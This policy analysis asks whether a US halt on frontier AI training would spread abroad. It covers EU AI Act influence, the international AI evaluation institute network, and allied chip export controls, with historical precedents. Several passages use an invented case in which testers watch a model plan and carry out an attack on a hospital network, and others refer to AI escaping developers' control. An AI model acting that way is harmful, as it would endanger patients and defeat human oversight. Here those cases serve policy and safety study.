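The most detailed forecast for AI was Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published three months before ChatGPT's release, when the AI Act was still a draft with no specific rules for general-purpose models. They expected companies to apply parts of the Act worldwide, especially large American technology companies selling "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought developers of foundation models, the general models on which others build products, might do the same. They also expected other countries to copy parts of the Act.

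Alex Engler was more doubtful in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, which Brookings published that June. He expected companies to differ widely in how well they could keep their European operations separate (recounted in Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

Nobody can yet test the main forecast, because the EU's July amendments delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (송, 2026, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*). Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) called the amendments more cosmetic than real and said that Brussels had only given itself more time. The EU also tightened parts of the Act, extending its bans to nonconsensual intimate deepfakes (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). Still, Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argued that announcing a sweeping law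 and then delaying it damages the EU's credibility, and that other governments may choose different approaches in the meantime. A government that softens a rule under commercial pressure before applying it would have trouble maintaining a halt for a year.

The rules for general-purpose models did take effect, and the EU wrote a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies had signed the whole code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. A year earlier, Kroet (2025) had counted 26 companies among the first to sign. Meta refused to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025), and no Chinese developer is on the list.

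These signatures are weak evidence that the EU's rules have become a global default. Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign, and Bertuzzi reported that signers could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Much of the safety chapter also resembles what some signers were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had both published plans for managing dangerous capabilities in 2023. The missing signatures matter more for a US halt, because most of the leading developers that signed are American and would be bound by the halt anyway, while the Chinese developers most likely to overtake them have not signed.

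A separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026 (CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*). Labelling costs companies little, but far more companies generate content than train general-purpose models, so the two codes' signatory counts aren't directly comparable.

Companies' own documents show some influence beyond Europe. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13% had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% cited the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it were headquartered outside the EU. That is about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Foreign companies that sell AI in Europe are legally obliged to follow the Act, although the article presents these companies as having no such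 obligation. Citing a law in a report is also weak evidence of how a company builds its products.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of AI developers' privacy documents, found that the developers still used the GDPR's vocabulary but that only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the EU's AI Act. Developers would not normally discuss dangerous capabilities in privacy policies, so this result is only suggestive.

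Some developers kept products out of Europe instead. According to an opinion piece from the Saudi-based FII Institute (2026), worries about regulation led the biggest publisher of open models, evidently Meta, to keep releases out of the EU in 2024 and 2025. Meta's licences for the image-reading Llama 3.2 models and for Llama 4 gave no rights to EU-based people or companies. At first, Meta was mainly worried about data protection law rather than the AI Act. The same piece cites a survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported delayed launches and a third had removed features to comply. The survey can't isolate the Act's effect because the Act does not apply in Britain. Still, developers can clearly withhold a model from one region while selling it in others.

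### Which countries copied the Act

Few foreign legislatures have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, apparently written in mid-2025, names Peru as the main imitator but says analysts doubt that Peru can enforce its laws. Norway is adopting the Act itself, as it does many EU laws because of its close ties to the single market. Brazil's Senate approved a bill modelled on the Act in late 2024, after industry had weakened it. A similar Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025. South Korea borrowed the Act's language of risk but attached much lighter duties and penalties. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland chose not to copy the Act.

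Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy EU rules. For frontier models, though, one of the closest parallels is a California law of September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, as the EU code also asks. It is hard to say how much the drafters took from the EU, since they could also draw on what the companies already did.

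CEPA cites the Act's complexity as one reason so few countries copied it. A halt would be much simpler to copy, because a short statute could forbid training above a set size, but that alone would not make governments want one. Crum expects governments to watch one another and borrow selectively, since none of them knows which AI rules work best. A foreign government would probably want to see the evidence behind a halt before imposing one, and would also need officials able to enforce it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that critics of the Brussels effect have long warned about poorer countries copying EU rules without the capacity to enforce them.

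### The five conditions applied to a halt

A halt on training is harder to confine to one region than almost any other AI rule. A model trained for America is also trained for Europe, so a developer can't do what Apple did and comply in only one region. But a developer can comply with a halt on release in one country by blocking the finished model there and selling it elsewhere. Fable 5 went offline worldwide in June only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

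But under an indivisible rule, a company must also choose between obeying everywhere and leaving the market. That choice is easy when compliance is cheap. 송 cites an estimate of €29,300 a year for keeping one high-risk system compliant, and Siegmann and Anderljung collected estimates that the draft Act's high-risk rules would cost a company 6 to 17% of what it spends on developing such a system. Under a halt, a developer could lose its next model and perhaps its place in the market.

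Let q be the share of a developer's worldwide revenue that comes from the halting market, and f the share it expects to lose by halting everywhere. If the halting government makes market access depend on stopping all frontier training, the developer does better by obeying when f is smaller than q. Suppose the San Francisco company in the invented case earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, the Paris company earns half in the United States, and the Hangzhou developer earns 5% in the EU and nothing in the United States. The table gives the largest loss each would accept before leaving the halting market.

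| Developer | US halt | EU halt |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Bound by US law | 20% of revenue |
| Paris | 50% of revenue | Bound by EU law |
| Hangzhou | 0% | 5% of revenue |

The Paris company might well obey an American halt of a few months. The Hangzhou developer, like the American carmakers that sold almost nothing in Europe, would have no commercial reason to comply. The comparison leaves out the money a developer saves by not training, which favours obeying, and the value of leading the industry later, which may matter more to investors than a year's revenue.

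The loss f also depends on what rivals do. It stays small if every serious competitor stops, because customers have nowhere better to go. If one competitor continues, f grows as its models improve, so a company that obeys the halt in the third month may leave the market in the twelfth. A halt that relies on market access is therefore most likely to fail after a foreign developer's models have surpassed the best ones built before the halt.

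Whether the order meets the condition that its target can't leave depends on how the government writes it. An order that bars developers who keep training from selling to the country's customers meets the condition, because those customers stay where they are. An order that only forbids training on the government's own territory targets an activity that can move abroad, much as a tax on financial trades does.

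Regulatory capacity is a greater problem for a halt than for a product rule. An inspector can test whether a chatbot on sale in Brussels complies with a safety rule, but cannot tell from that chatbot whether its developer is training another model in a different country. The developer could claim to have halted and keep selling its old model while training a new one.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to regulate more strictly than the EU. A halt would make US rules the stricter ones, and the US government would then have some influence over developers in Paris and London through their American customers. Halted American companies would also have a strong incentive to press for equally strict rules abroad, just as exporters lobby for rules that bind their local rivals.

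Foreign governments could still block the spread, a risk Bradford underrates. She used airlines as an example of an indivisible rule. The EU made every airline that landed at a European airport pay for emissions from the whole flight, even though only 9% of those from a San Francisco to London flight occurred in EU airspace. Airlines could hardly abandon Europe, so the scheme looked strong. But China barred its airlines from complying, the US Congress moved to let the US government do the same, and in late 2012 the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. A government that uses market access to stop training in Hangzhou or Paris would probably face similar resistance.

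### The closest precedents

The evidence on AI covers duties to document, test, label and report, along with decisions to delay or withhold products. It includes no case in which one country halted frontier development and developers elsewhere also stopped. Even the Honeywell decision blocked only one transaction, and General Electric carried on with the rest of its business.

The EU's treatment of genetically modified crops came closer to a halt, since it approved no new ones from 1998 to 2004. American farmers went on planting varieties of maize that the EU had not approved, and US maize exports to the EU fell almost to nothing. The farmers could absorb the loss because they sold most of their maize at home. Wheat growers depended much more on exports, and in May 2004 Monsanto shelved a modified wheat after many American and Canadian growers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan would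 refuse it. The two crops fit the comparison of f and q well. But Monsanto gave up one product among many, whereas a frontier developer would be giving up the work its future depends on.

The nearest case in AI concerned access to a service. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but kept it running elsewhere, and restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy information and age checks. Several other European authorities opened inquiries, but none imposed a similar stop. Shortly before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI let users worldwide keep their chats out of training, perhaps partly in response to the order.

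## Passing a finding on through the network of AI institutes

A government that halts frontier development could show other governments its evidence and ask them to halt too. Nine countries and the European Union already have institutes that test AI models and meet to compare methods, so an American finding about a dangerous model could reach London, Tokyo and Brussels within hours. But the institutes' network works on how to measure AI, and its 2026 documents don't set up a way to warn members about a particular model. Most of the institutes also have no power to stop a developer.

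### Members and mandate

The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Seoul Statement behind the network set no specific goals or mechanisms for the institutes' collaboration. The network's *Mission Statement* was also loose, with members promising to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate".

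In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American member is CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" as one aim of CAISI's participation and says CAISI will advocate for US interests. Other members might therefore wonder about the motive behind an American warning, especially one about a foreign competitor's model.

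The institutes also differ in funding and legal powers. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reports that the British institute has £100 million secured until 2030, but that funding for others, including the American one, is uncertain. The EU's AI Office can enforce the AI Act, while the British institute has no statutory powers over developers.

### What members have agreed about testing

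UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the points of agreement that the network's members published in February 2026. The members agreed that an evaluator should decide what a test is for before running it, describe the method so that others can repeat it, estimate the uncertainty and make the main findings clear to policymakers. They had not agreed on what information to share, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a complete AI system rather than the model alone.

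Five months later, the network published *Best Practice*, its first joint guidance. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers. It advises evaluators to score every model by the same rules but lets them adapt the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can make another perform below its ability. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions to refine the prompts and keeping the rest for the final score. Evaluators should also record the model version, the settings and whether the safeguards were on.

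Two institutes that followed this guidance could sensibly compare scores on a multiple-choice biology test. In the invented case, however, the testers watched a model plan and carry out an attack on a hospital network. The guidance doesn't cover agentic tests like this one, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It also excludes attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people cause harm. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that agents will get particular attention next.

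The guidance also leaves out how to interpret results, so the members still have no common score at which a model counts as dangerous. But 27 governments and the EU committed in May 2024 to developing shared risk thresholds, as Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported.

### Who has proposed a relay

Few proposals would use the institutes to pass on a warning, and most of those are vague. The most explicit is a treaty that the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory outlined in 2024 in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. The countries that signed it, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once the institutes judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control.

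*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out provisions for a treaty under which institutes would examine every model above a compute threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty's members "should ensure its development is paused". The treaty would leave enforcement to states. The provisions don't specify how many institutes must agree, or what happens if the American institute clears a model that the British one finds unacceptably risky. They would also pause only the model that the institutes judged, whereas a halt would cover every model at least as strong.

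A group of scientists took a more general approach in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). They wanted domestic AI safety authorities to commit to incident reporting, "tripwires" and contingency plans, and an international body to bring those authorities together. They also proposed early-warning thresholds, capability levels above which a model would need stricter checks. The statement does not specify what a tripwire would set off in other countries.

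Other proposals each cover part of how a finding would be passed on. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* recommends that members decide what kinds of information to share and build mechanisms for sharing it. *Safer together*, from the non-profit The Future Society, suggests protocols for emergency communication. IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a clearinghouse that would collect evidence of dangerous capabilities and coordinate its early sharing, but only among developers, US agencies and other private companies.

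*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the institutes have formal mandates for responding to a crisis, and that governments create domestic emergency powers with predefined trigger conditions and democratic checks. If several countries created such powers with the same trigger conditions, one finding could set off several halts.

Some proposals would bypass the institutes. Chatham House suggests that the UN's office for digital technology could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty would let a new international agency order a pause itself.

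### Four steps from a finding to foreign action

The Future Society considers existing ways of responding to cross-border AI risks inadequate, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026). Passing a finding on effectively would require an agreed format for findings, a second institute to repeat the test, a notice to the other members, and an authority in each country that can act on it.

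The members would first have to agree which findings deserve a warning. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed rule so far. It sorts incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that justify sharing information ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard"). Incidents involving help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of the developer's control are escalated at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. When the researchers applied the rule to ten incidents, it escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to make the poison ricin.

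Gomez and colleagues designed the immediate triggers for events that a developer observes in live use, but a halt may begin with a laboratory test. The researchers also found that the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier models mostly require developers to report an incident only after it has caused actual harm. The hospital finding would probably not have to be reported under either law, because nobody has yet used the model to attack a hospital.

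If the San Francisco model is unreleased, London can repeat the test only if the developer agrees to give it access. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but both developers cooperated voluntarily. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would have to accept one another's results, because each may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. Accepting a result would be quicker than repeating the test, but it would remove the independent check. Results can also differ because of what the tests include, as DeepSeek's and CAISI's did on how far V4 Pro trailed American models.

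The next obstacle is confidentiality. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information by the risk of sharing it with the network. She would share standards and definitions freely, and decide case by case whether to share test results from after a model's release. Her most restricted group includes results from before release, which a government would most need for an early halt. A leak could help rival companies or hostile states, and developers might stop giving the institutes access. She accepts that an institute might still share such results privately with a trusted ally.

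Frontier Model Forum (2026), published by the industry body for frontier developers, distinguishes voluntary information sharing, which can be informal and continuous, from incident reporting, which is formal notification of a designated authority. The network provides only for voluntary sharing, so an official in Tokyo who hears in a working group about a dangerous model gains useful information but has no duty to open a file on the model.

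A notice that an American model can attack hospitals would give the French government little information about the Paris company's model. To check that model for the same capability, French testers would need the tasks, the tools and the method used to elicit it, which are the details the institutes are most reluctant to circulate. UK AISI describes a Canadian paper that favours maximum transparency but would still withhold cyber and weapons datasets and insights into defeating safeguards. Passing on the findings behind a halt would probably require a small group of cleared staff who could exchange complete tests, with a shorter notice for everyone else.

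Even a perfect notice needs a recipient with the legal power to act on it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports on a meeting of 36 experts and concludes that regulators rarely have both the expertise to interpret what developers disclose and the authority to act on it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the action that follows a report as part of a reporting system's design. In the invented case, the AI Office could restrict the San Francisco model in Europe. CAISI could pass its evidence to BIS, which belongs to the same department and could send another letter. The British institute could only advise ministers, who have no law made for halting a model. Beijing would receive no information through the network and would need a separate channel.

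### How regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have officially shared safety findings across borders for decades. Under the rules of the Chicago Convention, the country that designed an aircraft sends safety information to the countries where the type is registered, and each of them decides what to do. In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, issued an emergency directive about false readings from a sensor.

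On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, belonging to Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after take-off and killed 157 people. This time most regulators acted without waiting for the FAA.

| March 2019 | Regulator | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China | Ordered its airlines to ground the type by 6 pm, citing similarities between the crashes |
| 11 | Indonesia | Announced a grounding for inspections |
| 11 | United States | Told foreign regulators that the type remained airworthy |
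| 12 | Singapore and Australia | Suspended flights by the type |
| 12 | United Kingdom, then the EU's aviation agency | Suspended flights by the type |
| 13 | Canada | Banned the type after reviewing new satellite tracking data |
| 13 | United States | Grounded the type later the same day |

China acted within a day of the crash, and the United States took about three and a half days. Investigators had not yet read the flight recorders, so the first regulators to act relied on the crash's resemblance to an earlier one involving the same new aircraft. The FAA waited until satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes. The early regulators turned out to be right, since in both crashes the same software had reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down.

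The grounding spread because each regulator could close its own airspace without asking anyone, and because everybody had seen the crash on the news. The official relay did not cause it, and for two days the messages sent through that relay were reassuring. The regulators were also all dealing with the same aircraft, whereas a finding about one AI model has to be established again for the next. An AI institute that received worrying news from abroad would usually have no public event to point to and no power to act on the news.

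The FAA was close to Boeing and had delegated part of the certification work to the company's employees. CAISI is in a somewhat similar position, since it depends on American developers for voluntary access to their unreleased models. If the network passed on warnings only from the leading developers' home institute, they might therefore come late. Other institutes should be able to send warnings too, although they could seldom test an unreleased American model.

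### The 1986 nuclear convention

The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout, and Moscow made a brief announcement that evening. By 26 September governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions. After Chernobyl, governments could use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.

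The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another country's radiation safety. The government concerned must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and give the IAEA the same information. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then add the probable cause, the characteristics of the release, weather conditions and measurements as they become available. Each party names a contact point available at all hours, and the IAEA forwards what it receives. The United States, China and the Soviet Union all joined.

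The AI network has no such duty to notify, no emergency form, no permanent contact points under a common rule and no neutral agency to act as intermediary. Members could fix some of this quickly, since a contact list and a two-page form would not need a treaty. The reporting practices agreed in 2026 would supply much of the form's content.

The nuclear trigger would be harder to copy. Inspectors can measure radiation in agreed units, even from abroad. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. No government admitted to a release, but scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals in Russia. A dangerous capability inside a laboratory gives off nothing that a foreign institute could detect, so a notification duty for AI would depend more on honesty, inspections and whistleblowers.

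The convention gives governments time to protect their own people, for example by restricting contaminated food, but doesn't require any country to shut a reactor. An AI warning could similarly give hospitals abroad time to repair their software while their governments argued about whether to join the halt.

### The risk of spreading a false alarm

Passing on a finding can also spread a mistake. In May 2011, during an outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany, officials in Hamburg named Spanish cucumbers as a source, and the EU's food alert system passed the warning on. Within a week, further tests showed that the bacteria on the cucumbers were a different strain, but buyers had already abandoned Spanish vegetables. The source was sprouts from a German farm. The EU set aside €210 million to compensate growers across Europe.

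Repeating a test before acting on its result can prevent many such errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 models tested have a dangerous capability, and that a test detects 90% of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It then flags 45 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones, so a positive result is right in 45 of 140 cases, or 32%. If a second institute retests those 140 and its errors are independent, it flags about 40 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones, so a double positive is right about 81% of the time. However, requiring two positives misses about ten dangerous models, compared with five for the first test alone.

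The improvement from a second test depends on the two institutes making independent errors. If both use the same tasks and software, they may be wrong about the same models. Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture". The network's common methods make results easier to compare but make the second test a weaker check on the first. The second institute should therefore write at least some of its own tasks.

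Repeating a test does not help if the institutes misread a sound result. Scholefield and colleagues recount an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is easier than helping a novice make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could make a weapon with the model's help. Such trials are slow, and the network's guidance does not cover them.

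The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the institute raising it asks governments to do. In its first notice, the institute could ask them only to test their own developers' models and alert people who defend hospitals and power grids. If the finding proved wrong, the institutes would have wasted some staff time. The institute could wait for a second institute to confirm the finding before asking governments to stop training, provided the confirmation came quickly. With an open-weight model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, a confirmation that took a month would come after the weights were public.

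If first notices were frequent, officials might stop responding to them quickly, for example after receiving ten unconfirmed alerts in a year. Gomez and colleagues warn that a trigger that is always on makes escalation meaningless. The institutes could limit this problem by recording the outcome of each alert and publishing the share that a second test confirmed.

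## Coordinating a halt with allied supply-chain countries

Most AI institutes can only advise, but several of their governments control supplies that frontier developers need. A Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the memory that goes into AI chips. If such countries joined a US halt, developers everywhere would soon struggle to buy new chips, though they would keep the ones they already had. Allies have also resisted when the United States imposed controls on them without their consent.

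### What each country could withhold

TSMC prints Nvidia's designs onto silicon wafers in Taiwan, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands and other machines and chemicals from Japan. Each processor then goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory, mostly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, and the finished chip goes to a data centre. The table gives rough estimates of how soon each government's refusal would have an effect.

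| Government | What it could withhold | When new chips would run short | Effect on a cluster already training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre hosts, such as the UAE, Malaysia and Norway | Electricity and operating permits | No effect on supply | Stops within hours |
| United States | Chip exports, repairs and software support | Days to weeks | Slower repairs after some weeks |
| Taiwan | Finished chips | Weeks | Fewer replacements after some months |
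| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | One to several months | Fewer replacements after some months |
| Japan | Coating machines, wafers and light-sensitive chemicals | Several months | Almost none in the first half-year |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines and their maintenance | Months for maintenance, over a year for new machines | Almost none in the first year |

The measures furthest from the data centre are slow because each later stage of the supply chain holds stocks and an advanced wafer spends about three months in the factory. They are also indiscriminate. An ASML machine prints chips for phones as well as for AI, so the Dutch government can't block only the chips meant for frontier training. Taiwan, however, could hold back particular chip shipments, and a host country could shut down a particular data centre.

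Japan used a measure of this kind in July 2019, when it began requiring individual licences to export three chipmaking materials to South Korea. South Korean factories used their stocks, found some supplies elsewhere and kept running.

None of the supply measures would stop chips that are already installed from running. In 2024 Meta reported that during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors interrupted the run 148 times and faulty memory 72 times. Even if each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost 1.3% of its chips in that period, or about 9% in a year at that rate.

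A supply cut would therefore work mainly by preventing growth. Suppose a developer normally doubles its computing power every year, at a steady rate. If it gets no new chips for twelve months, it can perform about 69% of the operations it otherwise would have in that time. If research speed fell in proportion, s in the catch-up formula would be 0.69. A developer that began six months behind would finish 0.69 × 12 − 6, or 2.3 months, beyond the frozen frontier instead of six.

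The number of partners Washington needs depends on whether it wants to cut off the supply of new chips or stop training on chips already installed. Making an advanced chip requires every stage of the supply chain, so one or two determined governments can cut off new supply to everyone except Chinese developers using Huawei's chips. Stopping training on installed chips requires the cooperation of every country that hosts a large enough cluster, because developers could move their training to any country that refused.

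### How the Netherlands and Japan followed the 2022 rules

Allies have coordinated chip controls before, though to deny technology to China rather than to stop their own developers. Washington pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking exports well before it issued its own rules in October 2022, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chinas Access*. The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls the American decision to consult allies but then act alone before they did "a major diplomatic gamble". If the allies had not followed, their toolmakers could have taken the business that American ones gave up.

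At a meeting on 27 January 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment (Mayer Brown, 2023). The Dutch trade minister did not announce her plans until March, in a letter to parliament, and Japan announced its own later that month.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | From 7 October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
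| Delay after the US rules | | 289 days | 329 days |
| Scope | AI chips, chipmaking tools and help from US persons | 23 types of chipmaking tool | Certain lithography and deposition tools |
| Destination | China | Any, with simpler licences for 42 countries and regions | Any outside the EU |

Unlike the United States, neither ally restricted its citizens' work for Chinese chip factories. The Dutch rules also left out some older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over exports of two of those models to advanced Chinese factories, and the Dutch government took over the licensing in September 2024. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes this as the usual pattern, in which the United States adopts a stricter control first and gives the two allies time to match it.

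Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment at first appeared to fall. China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue dropped by five percentage points in the last quarter of 2022, to 22%, but Digitimes attributed part of the industry's decline to China's Covid policy, and a global chip slump was also under way. Purchases then rose sharply, from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. ASML's sales to China grew from about €2.9 billion to €10.2 billion from 2022 to 2024. By mid-2024, China provided nearly half of Tokyo Electron's revenue.

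Chinese factories were buying ahead of the controls, and much of what they bought was uncontrolled equipment for older chips. These totals therefore can't be used to measure how much the controls held back advanced chipmaking. China still has no extreme ultraviolet machines, but in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced processor that a Chinese factory had made with deep ultraviolet machines. China's share of ASML's revenue was still 33% in 2025, and Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten chip tool export controls to China* forecast a fall to around 20% in 2026. That fall may be due as much to the equipment Chinese factories have already stockpiled as to tighter rules.

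Both delays were longer than the three to eight months that foreign developers might need to catch up during a US halt. A halt would also encourage chip stockpiling if governments announced controls months before enforcing them.

### The MATCH Act's 150 days

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, introduced in the US House of Representatives in April 2026, would replace persuasion with a deadline. Countries that make chipmaking equipment would have 150 days to match American controls on selling and servicing it. US agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for allies that were taking concrete steps. Once the deadline passed, the agencies would have to apply US controls directly to the equipment of any country that had not complied. The bill's covered items include foreign products with any controlled American content, however little.

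The act would let US agencies lift their controls if an ally adopted matching ones, but they would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened its own. The act would expire after five years. An American halt could use a similar mechanism, but an ally that took the full 240 days would take about as long as Japan did in 2023.

Congress is trying to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill, and a final vote is expected before the end-of-year recess (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). At the end of November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands in opposing the bill. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*).

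The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands would try to stop the MATCH Act from taking effect even if Congress adopted it. He also complained that the act covers technologies that can't be used to make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). Sterling's *Netherlands to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite ASML dispute* (2026) reports that the Dutch and US governments already agree on keeping the tools for AI chips from China but disagree about less advanced equipment. A halt aimed at frontier training might therefore meet less Dutch resistance than the MATCH Act, provided that the US government asked first.

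### The Soviet gas pipeline

The quarrel resembles one that the United States lost in 1982. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from completing sales for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for compressors that European companies had agreed to supply (Congressional Research Service, 1982). In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made oil and gas equipment under American licences.

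Western European governments wanted the gas, and their companies had signed contracts before the sanctions began. They also resented that American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union. In August the French government ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to keep making and shipping compressors. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), which backed the sanctions, acknowledged that this renewed the strain on relations with Europe. The first three compressors left Le Havre for Riga soon afterwards. Time's *Principles vs. Pride* called the shipment an open challenge to the embargo.

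Washington banned exports to Dresser's subsidiary and to Creusot-Loire, the French company that had the compressors shipped. Dresser also cut off its subsidiary's access to engineering data on a computer in Pittsburgh, an early case of a government order ending remote access. But British, Italian and German companies also defied the ban. In September a court in The Hague rejected the American claim to jurisdiction and ordered the Dutch subsidiary of another American company to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union.

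Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, and gas was flowing to France by early 1984. In *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*, the CIA had thought it most likely that the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique would make 40 of the General Electric rotors itself. The agency expected serious difficulty only if the Soviets had to rely mainly on their own resources. But an American diplomat interviewed by ADST, an oral-history archive, recalled that the dispute made European governments examine their dependence on insecure gas supplies.

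The United States has more control over chips than it had over rotors, because Alsthom-Atlantique already had the designs and the factory to make rotors, while no European company can make a substitute for Nvidia's chips. However, the Paris company in the invented case would already have its chips installed, and Washington would have as little power over them as it had over the compressors waiting in Le Havre.

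### Laws that forbid obedience

A blocking law forbids companies from obeying a foreign government's order. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers prohibit people doing business in Britain from complying with foreign measures that damage British trading interests. Ministers used it in the pipeline dispute in 1982, when they told several companies to ignore the American ban.

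The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 to counter US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It forbids EU companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in an annex, lets them sue for losses those laws cause, and allows the Commission to grant exceptions. US export controls on chips are not in the annex. The Commission could add new laws to it, but the European Parliament and member governments would have time to object.

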